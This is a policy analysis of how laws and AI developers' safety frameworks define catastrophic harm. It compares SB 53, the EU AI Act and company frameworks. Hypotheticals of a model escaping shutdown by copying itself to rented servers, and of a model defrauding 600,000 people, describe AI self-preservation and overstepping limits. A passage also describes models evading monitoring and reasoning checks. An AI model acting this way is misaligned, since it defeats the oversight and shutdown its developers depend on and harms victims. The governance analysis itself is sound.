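Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's columns contain few firm answers. COVID-19 is Anthropic's benchmark, so it qualifies. September 11 is uncertain because Anthropic has in mind events that destabilise global systems. The attacks led to two wars and changed air travel everywhere, but trade, finance and government kept working. Google DeepMind would presumably call September 11 severe, but an outsider can only guess whether its staff would call the Tokyo attack or NotPetya "severe" or put them in the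 lower category of "significant".

The results also change if SB 53's other conditions apply again. The Tokyo attack would still count if a model had given the cult expert help, because sarin is a chemical weapon. September 11 would not count if a model had only helped the hijackers plan, because they used none of the weapons on the law's list and fully controlled the attack themselves. NotPetya would not count because human officers directed it, and the CrowdStrike outage would not count because it was an accident with no loss of control. Two of the four events that meet or probably meet California's figures would therefore no longer count if people had used a model as a tool. In these cases, the list of conduct limits the law far more than the choice between 50 casualties and 2,000 does.

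### Many small frauds

Suppose a model running without supervision persuades 600,000 people, over ten months, to pay a $2,000 deposit on flats that don't exist. The losses come to $1.2 billion. The conduct itself fits SB 53, which includes "theft by false pretense", meaning theft by lying to the owner. (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note on the matching Illinois definition, lists "fraud" as a separate crime. The statutes don't, so a fraud that took nobody's property might not fit.)

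It is unclear whether 600,000 payments are a single incident. An insurer might say they had one cause, because one model used one method. But there were 600,000 separate conversations, and a court would probably conclude that legislators meant to exclude such cases when they cut "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft. The state's lawyers could cite the California Legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", but a general instruction is rarely enough to restore words that legislators removed.

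The method of theft could change the answer. If the same model broke into one payment company and took $2,000 from each of 600,000 accounts in a night, almost anyone would call it a single incident. The theft would then clearly pass the threshold, even though the victims and the total would be the same.

In both versions, the fraud falls short of OpenAI's definition even when the payments are added up, because the total loss of $1.2 billion is only 0.6% of $200 billion. To reach $200 billion at $2,000 each, the model would have to defraud 100 million people. Fraud on this scale is also far from Anthropic's examples of catastrophe. It might reach Google DeepMind's severe level if "expected harm" means a total, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how large the total must be and has no capability level specifically for fraud.

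### Lasting loss of control without immediate deaths

In the second hypothetical case, a model copies itself to rented servers in several countries and pays for them by doing ordinary freelance work online. Its developer can't find all the copies or shut them down. Two years later, nobody has been hurt.

This fits the term "loss of control" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It doesn't yet fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because there are no casualties and little economic damage. Nobody can undo the escape, so in one sense it could meet OpenAI's criterion that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", but that criterion concerns severe harms that follow inevitably, and nobody knows whether any will follow.

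Under SB 53, the answer depends on whether the subject is risk or harm. The model has evaded its developer's control, which is on the law's list of conduct, but it has not killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, so no catastrophic risk has materialised. There may still be a catastrophic risk, because an AI system that nobody can stop could foreseeably do great damage later. The strength of that argument depends on what the model can do. It would be persuasive for a model that could attack a power grid but not for one that can only write advertising copy.

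Anthropic's wording fits best. Under its sabotage threshold, raising the odds of a later catastrophe can itself be the harm, even if there are no victims yet. An escaped model would not necessarily meet that threshold, which is mainly about AI systems that organisations rely on heavily. But if the escape made a global catastrophe much more likely, it would be hard to deny that the escape was a catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense.

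Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model's escape that lasted for years might belong in either of two tiers. The framework puts its level for models that might undermine human control in the lower, "significant" tier, but puts its levels for automated AI research in the upper tier, partly because such research could reduce society's ability to manage the risks of AI.

If the model had instead permanently locked its developer out of a $3 billion data centre, the event would clearly have met SB 53's definition, even if the model then did nothing with the machines. The law counts any loss of property and doesn't exclude the developer's own, so the company would have lost more than $1 billion in property in a single incident in which the model evaded the company's control.

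## Compliance documents that adopt the statutory figures

Anthropic and OpenAI each use two definitions of severe harm, their own and the much lower threshold in SB 53. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Both companies wrote separate compliance frameworks, though a company could also meet the requirement by adding the statutory definition to its existing safety framework.

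### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Anthropic's announcement says the framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. The framework sets out capability tiers for assessing models in these areas and describes Anthropic's safeguards, its protection of model weights and its response to safety incidents.

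Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the statutory figures or the capabilities that would place a model in each tier. California's figures still apply, because a company can't meet a legal duty about catastrophic risk by using its own definition of the term.

When Anthropic published this document, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was in force and did not define catastrophic risk. Anthropic added its own plain-meaning definition in version 3.0, in February 2026, which left it with two competing definitions.

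After that revision, the compliance framework also covered more kinds of weapons and attacks than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of the policy no longer covered cyber operations or radiological and nuclear weapons. The compliance framework, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier, covers all of them. If a future Claude model could shut down a power grid on its own, Anthropic could assess it under the framework's cyber tiers, but the policy has no threshold for that ability. The policy does have a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic didn't list among the framework's risk areas.

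The compliance framework sorts models into tiers, whereas in version 3.0 Anthropic stopped specifying AI Safety Levels for future models, an approach it had come to consider too rigid.

Anthropic seems to accept California's definition for legislation, although its own policy uses a looser definition that probably requires much more severe harm. In a June 2026 proposal for regulating advanced AI, it recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's (Anthropic, 2026). The proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

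### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its compliance framework on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and said the new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations.

OpenAI defines the framework's central term, "systemic risk", as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from its most advanced models. It gives the example of a single incident with "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" in which a model played a material part.

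Most of this definition comes from SB 53, but the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A nerve-agent attack that killed 15 people and seriously injured 40 would meet California's threshold, with 55 casualties, but would fall far short of a threshold of 50 fatalities.

In the introduction, OpenAI explains that by "systemic" risks it means both catastrophic risks under SB 53 and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. This reference to the law's own definition covers the nerve-agent attack on paper, even though the attack doesn't match OpenAI's summary of the statute. The word "including" also means the figures are examples, so they don't exclude harms below them.

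The summary could still mislead people who use it. An employee who treated 50 deaths as the threshold for choosing which scenarios to study might discard a chemical attack that injures many more people than it kills. OpenAI could prevent this by adding "or serious injuries" to the summary.

In other respects, OpenAI's wording is broader than California's. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while OpenAI's cyber category includes attacks that a model makes easier for human hackers. OpenAI also omits the law's exclusions, such as the one for information that people could find without an AI model.

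OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" in both its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't define the term separately, but its example starts at just over 50 deaths, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. Anyone quoting an OpenAI statement about severe harm therefore needs to check which document it comes from.

### Whether the lower figure changed any threshold

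OpenAI's compliance document sorts models into three tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the much lower harm figure had affected the document's capability thresholds, models should reach its upper tiers more easily than they reach High and Critical in the OpenAI Preparedness Framework. The table compares the thresholds in the areas that both documents measure in similar terms.

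| Area | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tier 2: helps people with basic training create known threats | High | Same wording |
| Biological and chemical | Tier 3: helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help | Critical | Same wording |
| Cyber | Tier 2: gives small organisations substantial help by removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | High: removes the same bottlenecks, with no mention of who benefits | Slightly narrower in the compliance framework |
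| Cyber | Tier 3: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical | Same wording |

The lower figure did not lower any of these thresholds. The only one that changed, Tier 2 for cyber, rose slightly. OpenAI's examples for that tier are also demanding and include technical novelty and long, stealthy campaigns, neither of which is part of the High threshold.

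OpenAI had little reason to change anything for biological weapons, because it tests whether a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. A model with that ability could contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000, depending on the pathogen and how the attacker releases it.

Cyberattacks are different because they can cause $1 billion in damage much more easily than $200 billion. The NotPetya malware probably destroyed more than $1 billion in property, and it spread by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had already patched and by stealing passwords with familiar methods. A model in Tier 1, OpenAI's lowest tier, may give material technical help to active hacking operations as long as the methods are known, so it could help with an attack on NotPetya's scale and remain in that tier. If OpenAI had derived its cyber tiers from a $1 billion loss, it would probably have drawn the line between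 the first two tiers lower.

OpenAI could reasonably defend using the same High threshold with both harm figures by arguing that it was already low enough. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes the danger at High as a large increase in the volume of existing cyberattacks, many of which would cost far less than hundreds of billions of dollars. But this defence also suggests that neither figure had much influence on where OpenAI set the threshold.

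Tier 3 of the compliance framework has the same wording as OpenAI's Critical level, so if OpenAI is right that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, the model also belongs in Tier 3.

Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the compliance framework doesn't attach particular safeguards to its tiers or halt development of Critical models. OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and if it isn't, the company won't deploy the model without further safeguards. The compliance framework's risk assessment applies mainly to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around human oversight.

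### Systemic risk under EU law

The rest of OpenAI's compliance framework draws more on EU law than on California law. Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a figure for deaths or losses. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses and products that build on a model.

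The EU AI Act uses a number to decide which models to cover. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so some models will come under the European rules but not under SB 53.

The AI Act requires that a systemic risk be able to spread at scale, which is nearly the opposite of California's single-incident rule. If a model carried out 600,000 separate $2,000 frauds, they would probably fall outside SB 53, but under the AI Act their reach is a reason to treat the risk as systemic. Harm to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, could also qualify under the Act even if it killed no one and damaged no property.

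The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists features that can make a risk more serious, including speed, cascading effects and difficulty of reversal, but sets no casualty or dollar figure for any of them.

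Under the Code, developers define their risk tiers by what models can do. METR (2025) published a framework template based mainly on this chapter, which takes developers through identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. OpenAI's compliance framework follows the same sequence under almost identical headings.

OpenAI also took much of its description of the four risks from the Code. Its entry for loss of control begins with the Code's idea of people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It then adds language from California's law about a model evading its developer's or user's control, along with the law's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft.

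European law seems to have changed OpenAI's framework more than California's figures did. The Preparedness Framework places a model's ability to deceive its overseers or undermine safeguards in the research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. The compliance framework has three tiers for loss of control, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can evade monitoring. At Tier 2, a model can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests, including checks of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI self-improvement, but they still describe a level of deceptive ability that OpenAI can test for, which the Preparedness Framework does not.

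The Code's harmful manipulation category has had less effect. The compliance framework restores this subject, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework, and treats influence operations and election interference as systemic risks. But OpenAI sets no capability tier for them and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. The European Commission is responsible for deciding whether this is enough under the Code.

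### One document for two regimes

OpenAI defines "systemic" to cover both European and California law, so a risk belongs on its list if it meets either law's definition. An election campaign that relies on AI-generated deception can qualify under European law even if no one is killed or injured, and an attack that seriously injures 51 people can qualify under California law.

In California, the document is the framework that SB 53 requires, while in Europe it is a public summary of a fuller safety and security framework. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the European code.

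OpenAI also treats the Safety and Security Model Reports it writes for Europe as the transparency reports that California requires. It promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. For models covered by the AI Act, a serious incident or a material change in capabilities can also lead to an update.

Combining the regimes is practical because they require many of the same things. CSIS compared state and international rules and found four recurring measures, including a regularly updated safety framework. In its post introducing version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic cited its compliance framework as part of its public documentation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code.

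### The dispute over one framework or two

Google DeepMind apparently uses one framework for everything. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, has a five-step process that ends with assessing the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, argues that this clearer structure makes it easier to see how Google puts some of its legal obligations into practice. The framework already had a level for harmful manipulation, one of the risks that the European code requires developers to assess.

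The researcher and colleagues argued in an earlier post that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need separate compliance frameworks. The review of version 3.1 repeats that conclusion without the reasons.

OpenAI's documents support the researcher's view. The compliance framework repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for weapons and hacking, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions. It also combines California's definition of severity with Europe's, so OpenAI could have added its own, higher definition as a third and explained which decisions depend on it.

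The case against keeping two separate documents is weaker for Anthropic, because its documents cover different risks. If Anthropic merged them, it would have to put cyberattacks and nuclear weapons back into the Responsible Scaling Policy or explain that the merged document includes them only because the law requires it.

Anthropic gives roughly that reason for keeping the documents apart. In version 3.4 of the policy, it writes that it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and its main measures against them, rather than expand the policy to cover every legal obligation. In its December announcement, it added that the policy should reflect what it considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. This is a good reason to distinguish legal requirements from the company's own priorities, but separate chapters of one document could also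 do that.

OpenAI says it keeps the Preparedness Framework separate from its compliance document partly to advance the science of managing severe risks. It also wants the framework to reflect its changing practices, so the framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" and doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. Including models regardless of computing power matters because the laws may not cover small but dangerous ones. But OpenAI could do this in a single document that states which parts apply to all models and which apply only to those above a legal threshold.

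Flexibility is a stronger argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the compliance document. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and it might have revised the policy less freely if each change had also altered a document that the law requires. OpenAI presents material changes to its compliance framework to two boards or board committees and publishes its justification within 30 days. A company might also set more ambitious goals in a voluntary policy, where missing them is less likely to become a legal problem.

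But this freedom also applies to promises that outsiders want kept. Anthropic praised SB 53 for preventing developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models became more capable or competition increased. It then used its compliance framework, not its Responsible Scaling Policy, to comply with that law. Two months later, Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause from the policy. It did so openly and explained why, but that promise was in the voluntary document. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is also in its voluntary document.

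A single framework leaves doubt about which risks it covers if its definition of severity is vague. Google DeepMind sets no figure for "severe" and has no lower tier for hacking. If its staff didn't consider an autonomous attack that destroyed $1.5 billion in property to be severe, its framework would have no capability level for a harm that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. A sentence adopting the statutory definition, like the one in OpenAI's introduction, would remove that doubt.

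Two documents can also become inconsistent. When OpenAI announced changes to the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, it did not publish matching changes to the compliance framework, whose tiers repeat many of the same thresholds. The *Change record* (2026) of ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published policies, shows no substantive change to the compliance framework as of 10 September. If OpenAI changes a shared threshold in the Preparedness Framework, it will have to amend the compliance framework too or use different thresholds for the same ability.

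## Whether the definitions are converging

Definitions of severe harm could converge in their figures, in the dangers they cover, or in how they require developers to respond to a serious risk, and the evidence differs for each. Legislators have settled on one set of figures, but developers have not adopted it in their safety frameworks. The lists of dangers have become more alike, partly because of European rules. There is broad agreement on how to look for severe risks and much less on when a developer has to stop.

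The best-known evidence is CSIS's comparison of nine texts, which runs to June 2026. CSIS found that the texts converge on how to govern frontier models but diverge on what to govern. Six are state bills, including the vetoed SB 1047, and the others are the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS deliberately left out the frameworks that companies such as OpenAI and Google apply to their own models, so the comparison can't show whether companies' definitions are moving towards the legal ones.

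### Figures in laws and bills

The legal figures have converged almost completely. California, New York and Illinois all use 50 casualties and $1 billion, and CSIS reports that Massachusetts's pending bill also uses 50 casualties. CSIS suggests that the final version of California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had set a benchmark that industry could accept, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. If so, the states agree because the figures were politically convenient, not because four legislatures separately judged them to be right.

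Members of Congress have used the same figures. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call (2026), it defined catastrophic risk by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft left out the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Under that wording, 600,000 separate frauds of $2,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total, could have met the definition.

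The rule returned seven weeks later, on 23 July, when Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill's definition has the same figures and single-incident rule as California's, and most of the same list of conduct (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

California's SB 53 counts expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has the same figures but adds "cyber weapon" to the list and replaces "expert-level" with assistance that isn't publicly available. An attack like NotPetya, one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history, would not count under SB 53 if human officers directed it, even if a model had written the malware. It probably would count under the federal bill, provided that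 the malware was a "cyber weapon", a term the bill doesn't define.

The bill would also turn the shared definition into a single national one. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so for now it shows only what some legislators want.

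Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that sent Congress proposals in June 2026, treated the definition of severe harm differently. Anthropic recommended California's definition, but only in a footnote. The main text of its proposal refers to "significant death, injury, or damage" without giving a figure, so a legislator could copy it without noticing that one was missing. OpenAI's proposal uses the term "severe risk". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated critique of that proposal, objects that the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability rely on the term "without a definition". The omission is strange because OpenAI is the only leading developer whose own safety framework defines severe harm numerically.

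### Figures in safety frameworks

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is the best candidate for an example of a company moving towards the legal figures, but its figures did not change between its draft of February 2025 and the 20 August version of its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). In the draft, xAI (2025) said it would focus on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of an attack, either with weapons of mass destruction or by cyberterrorists against critical infrastructure, that would kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

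xAI's February draft came four months before New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with almost the same figures, and five months before the California committee analysed a version of SB 53 that also had them. The timing means that legislators didn't invent the figures entirely on their own, but it doesn't prove that they took them from xAI, since bills circulate in draft for months and all three documents could have had a common source.

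On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced its own figures with California's. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes the full statutory definition in a footnote and says that it covers risks including, but not limited to, those in the definition. Using one document with the legal threshold as a minimum was the simplest of the available solutions.

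It lasted six months, until a new version took effect on 30 June 2026. The new version (xAI, 2026) gives no casualty or dollar figures and doesn't quote California's definition. It refers to "severe or systemic harm" and takes much of its vocabulary from the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 still applies to xAI regardless of this wording.

Other companies describe severity in words. Meta's second framework, announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), is about "severe, large-scale outcomes". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), revised in February, tracks capabilities that could "threaten national security or pose at-scale public safety risks", where "at-scale" could mean a hundred people or a million. Amazon's thresholds, as METR quotes them, describe capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks".

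| Developer | Severity wording in 2025 | Severity wording in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Unchanged |
| Anthropic | No definition of "catastrophic" | The gravest harms, such as existential threats; COVID-19 as a benchmark for novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe", with no figure | "Severe", with no figure, and a lower "significant" tier for some risks |
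| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion; California's definition from 30 December | "Severe or systemic harm", with no figure |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions were closer in late 2023, when both referred to hundreds of billions of dollars, than they are now. Of the four companies in the table, only OpenAI still has a figure in its safety framework.

OpenAI wrote its definition before California passed SB 53, so the definition alone would be weak evidence against convergence. But OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to lower the figure in May 2026, when it published its compliance framework, and did not. Anthropic's current definition is clearer evidence, because the company wrote it two months after the law took effect and stated that it was not adopting a statutory one.

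### The dangers the documents cover

The evidence of convergence is stronger in the lists of dangers. Biological weapons and cyberattacks appear in nearly every document, and in 2026 loss of control became almost as common. CSIS traces its spread in state texts from SB 53 to the Massachusetts bill, the Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act. Companies were adding it too. METR's December 2025 survey lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta, but Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control as a third area.

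Microsoft is unusually direct about why it revised its framework. In its change log, it describes the February revision as an update "following finalization" of the EU Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53, and lists two new tracked capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Neither American law covers manipulation, so that addition must have come from the EU Code. xAI added manipulation in June and cited the Code as the source of its terminology. OpenAI did much the same in its compliance framework.

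Some of this agreement is still in name only. Microsoft has four risk levels, from low to critical, for weapons, hacking and autonomy. It has no levels for loss of control or manipulation, and says it is researching how to evaluate models for these risks and what level of risk to accept.

The causal tests have also moved closer together, which may matter more than a change in the figures would. Under Meta's first framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A developer could conclude that its model did not whenever a rival's model offered the same help. Under the second version, the test is whether the model would "substantially contribute", which is close to California's "materially contribute". A model that shortened the work on a nerve agent from two years to six months might not have met the old test, if the attackers could have made the agent without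 it, but would probably meet the new one.

Important differences remain between companies and legislators. Automated AI research is one of the three dangers that METR found most often in company policies, but it isn't on the list of conduct in California's SB 53. Every state definition includes extortion and theft by an unsupervised model, but the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no separate category for them. Anthropic's proposal to Congress falls somewhere between the two. It gives priority to biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, but doesn't list chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

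### What a developer has to do

CSIS found four obligations in all nine texts: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. It also cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that found many of the EU Code's measures already in companies' own frameworks. This agreement is substantial, but the texts are not independent of each other. CSIS points out that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on several of them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation.

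All four obligations concern finding and managing a risk. CSIS found no consensus among the states on what should happen if the risk remains too high. New York's legislators dropped their ban on releasing models that pose such a risk. Even states with the same definition impose different duties. Illinois requires outside audits, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used third parties. Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

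Companies also differ on whether they would pause. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies it surveyed and conditions for halting development in eight. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk, whereas Anthropic no longer implies that it would pause if other developers didn't.

OpenAI and Microsoft define High risk for biological and chemical weapons in nearly the same way, but they treat models that meet the definition very differently. Both rate a model High if it gives meaningful help with a known biological or chemical weapon to someone with a modest technical education. Microsoft then adds safeguards, tests the model again, and requires a rating of low or medium before release. OpenAI dropped a similar rule in 2025. It now leaves the rating at High and judges the safeguards instead.

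xAI provides something like a natural experiment. Between August and December 2025 it replaced its own severity figures with California's, which halved the number of people and added serious injuries. Its main conditions for release stayed the same. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. If the severity definition had determined those limits, at least one of them should have changed. The June 2026 version drops both numbers from its account of how xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable, along with the casualty figures.

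The FRONTIER Act would attach much heavier consequences to the shared figures. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is a risk rather than an event, it is "present" as soon as a model creates a material chance of harm to more than 50 people, even if the harm itself is years away. Read literally, the definition would make the threshold for stopping a model hardly any higher than the threshold for writing about it in a framework. A court might well read some urgency into the word "imminent", however.

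### Whether they should converge

There are good reasons for a law and a safety framework to use different definitions. A company facing a fine can fairly expect the law to set a clear threshold, and a court can count deaths and serious injuries more easily than it can recognise the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" in Anthropic's policy. A safety team, however, can't study every risk. Suppose one scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths, and another has a 1 in 20 chance of killing 100, or five expected deaths. Both may be catastrophic risks under SB 53, so the statutory definition doesn't help the team decide where to spend its time.

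Neither point is conclusive. SB 53's figures are exact, but a court would still have to decide what was foreseeable, what was material and what was a single incident. The EU regulates the same companies without a casualty figure. Limited staff time is a reason to rank scenarios, not to exclude the smaller ones. A team could use 50 casualties as its minimum and spend nine-tenths of its time on pandemics, as xAI's December framework would have allowed.

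Cost is a better reason for having two thresholds. Describing a risk in a public document costs little, while halting the development of a leading model could cost a company billions of dollars. It makes sense to require the description for an attack that might kill 60 people and to require a halt only for much larger disasters. On this view, California's figures can differ from OpenAI's without contradicting them.

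One argument for a common definition is that it would help the public understand the documents. OpenAI defines "severe harm" differently in two documents, so a reader of one could misread a promise in the other. OpenAI could fix this by using a different term in each document, without changing either threshold.

A more serious worry is that developers will choose whichever definition is easier to meet when they make voluntary promises, though they can't do so for their legal duties. A developer can disclose its approach to risks above 50 casualties, as the law requires, and promise to hold back a model only for risks above 2,000. The public would then get a description of the risks in between but no commitment to act on them. xAI's and Anthropic's decisions to drop their figures are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Anthropic dropped its figures in 2024, before there was any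 such law to avoid, and xAI may have done so because it was rewriting its document for European regulators.

Congress could also create a common definition by overriding state laws, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that doing so before the federal system is ready could leave a period with no working rules. Although the institute was criticizing OpenAI's proposal, the FRONTIER Act carries some of the same risk because it would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks and officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements.

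The cost argument would also weaken if the FRONTIER Act passed, because the 50-person figure would then govern suspensions as well as disclosure. Anthropic's proposal raises the same difficulty because it recommends California's definition and also sets out ways for an agency to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. A developer could satisfy its own safety framework, whose threshold is in the thousands, and still be ordered to stop. California's legislators never explained why they chose 50, and they needed it mainly for disclosure and reporting. Congress would need a much better justification for using that figure to shut down a model.

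## What the state laws make enforceable

California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe, disclose and report, and nearly all of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. For most breaches, the state can only seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. The law does not give the state power to block or suspend a model.

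### Duties that depend on the definition

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | What the definition decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Which risks the framework must cover |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | Nothing |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Large frontier developers | Which assessments to summarise |
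| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Which assessments to summarise |
| Make no false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | Which subjects the ban covers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of incident |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | One of the two grounds for protection |

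The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, incident response, and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish such assessments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under the enacted law, the public learns least about models that a company uses but hasn't released.

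No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not misrepresent how it implements or complies with its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers more than risks that meet the law's casualty threshold. It applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53, whether or not anyone is in danger. An engineer's fear of an accident that could kill 30 people would not meet the first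 condition, but finding that the company was ignoring its own framework would meet the second.

If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Kodama and Chen add that every California employee, not just risk staff, is protected when reporting a breach of the law.

SB 53's penalty clause sets fines only for large frontier developers, though smaller companies that have trained a frontier model must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk.

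### What the law leaves to the developer

The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer must explain how it sets its capability thresholds, describe its safeguards, and explain how it reviews risks before releasing a model. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds, requires no particular safeguards, and sets no maximum for the risk that remains.

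A company could therefore write that it will release a model whenever its chief executive judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. If it covered the other topics and the chief executive made that judgement each time, it would probably comply with the law.

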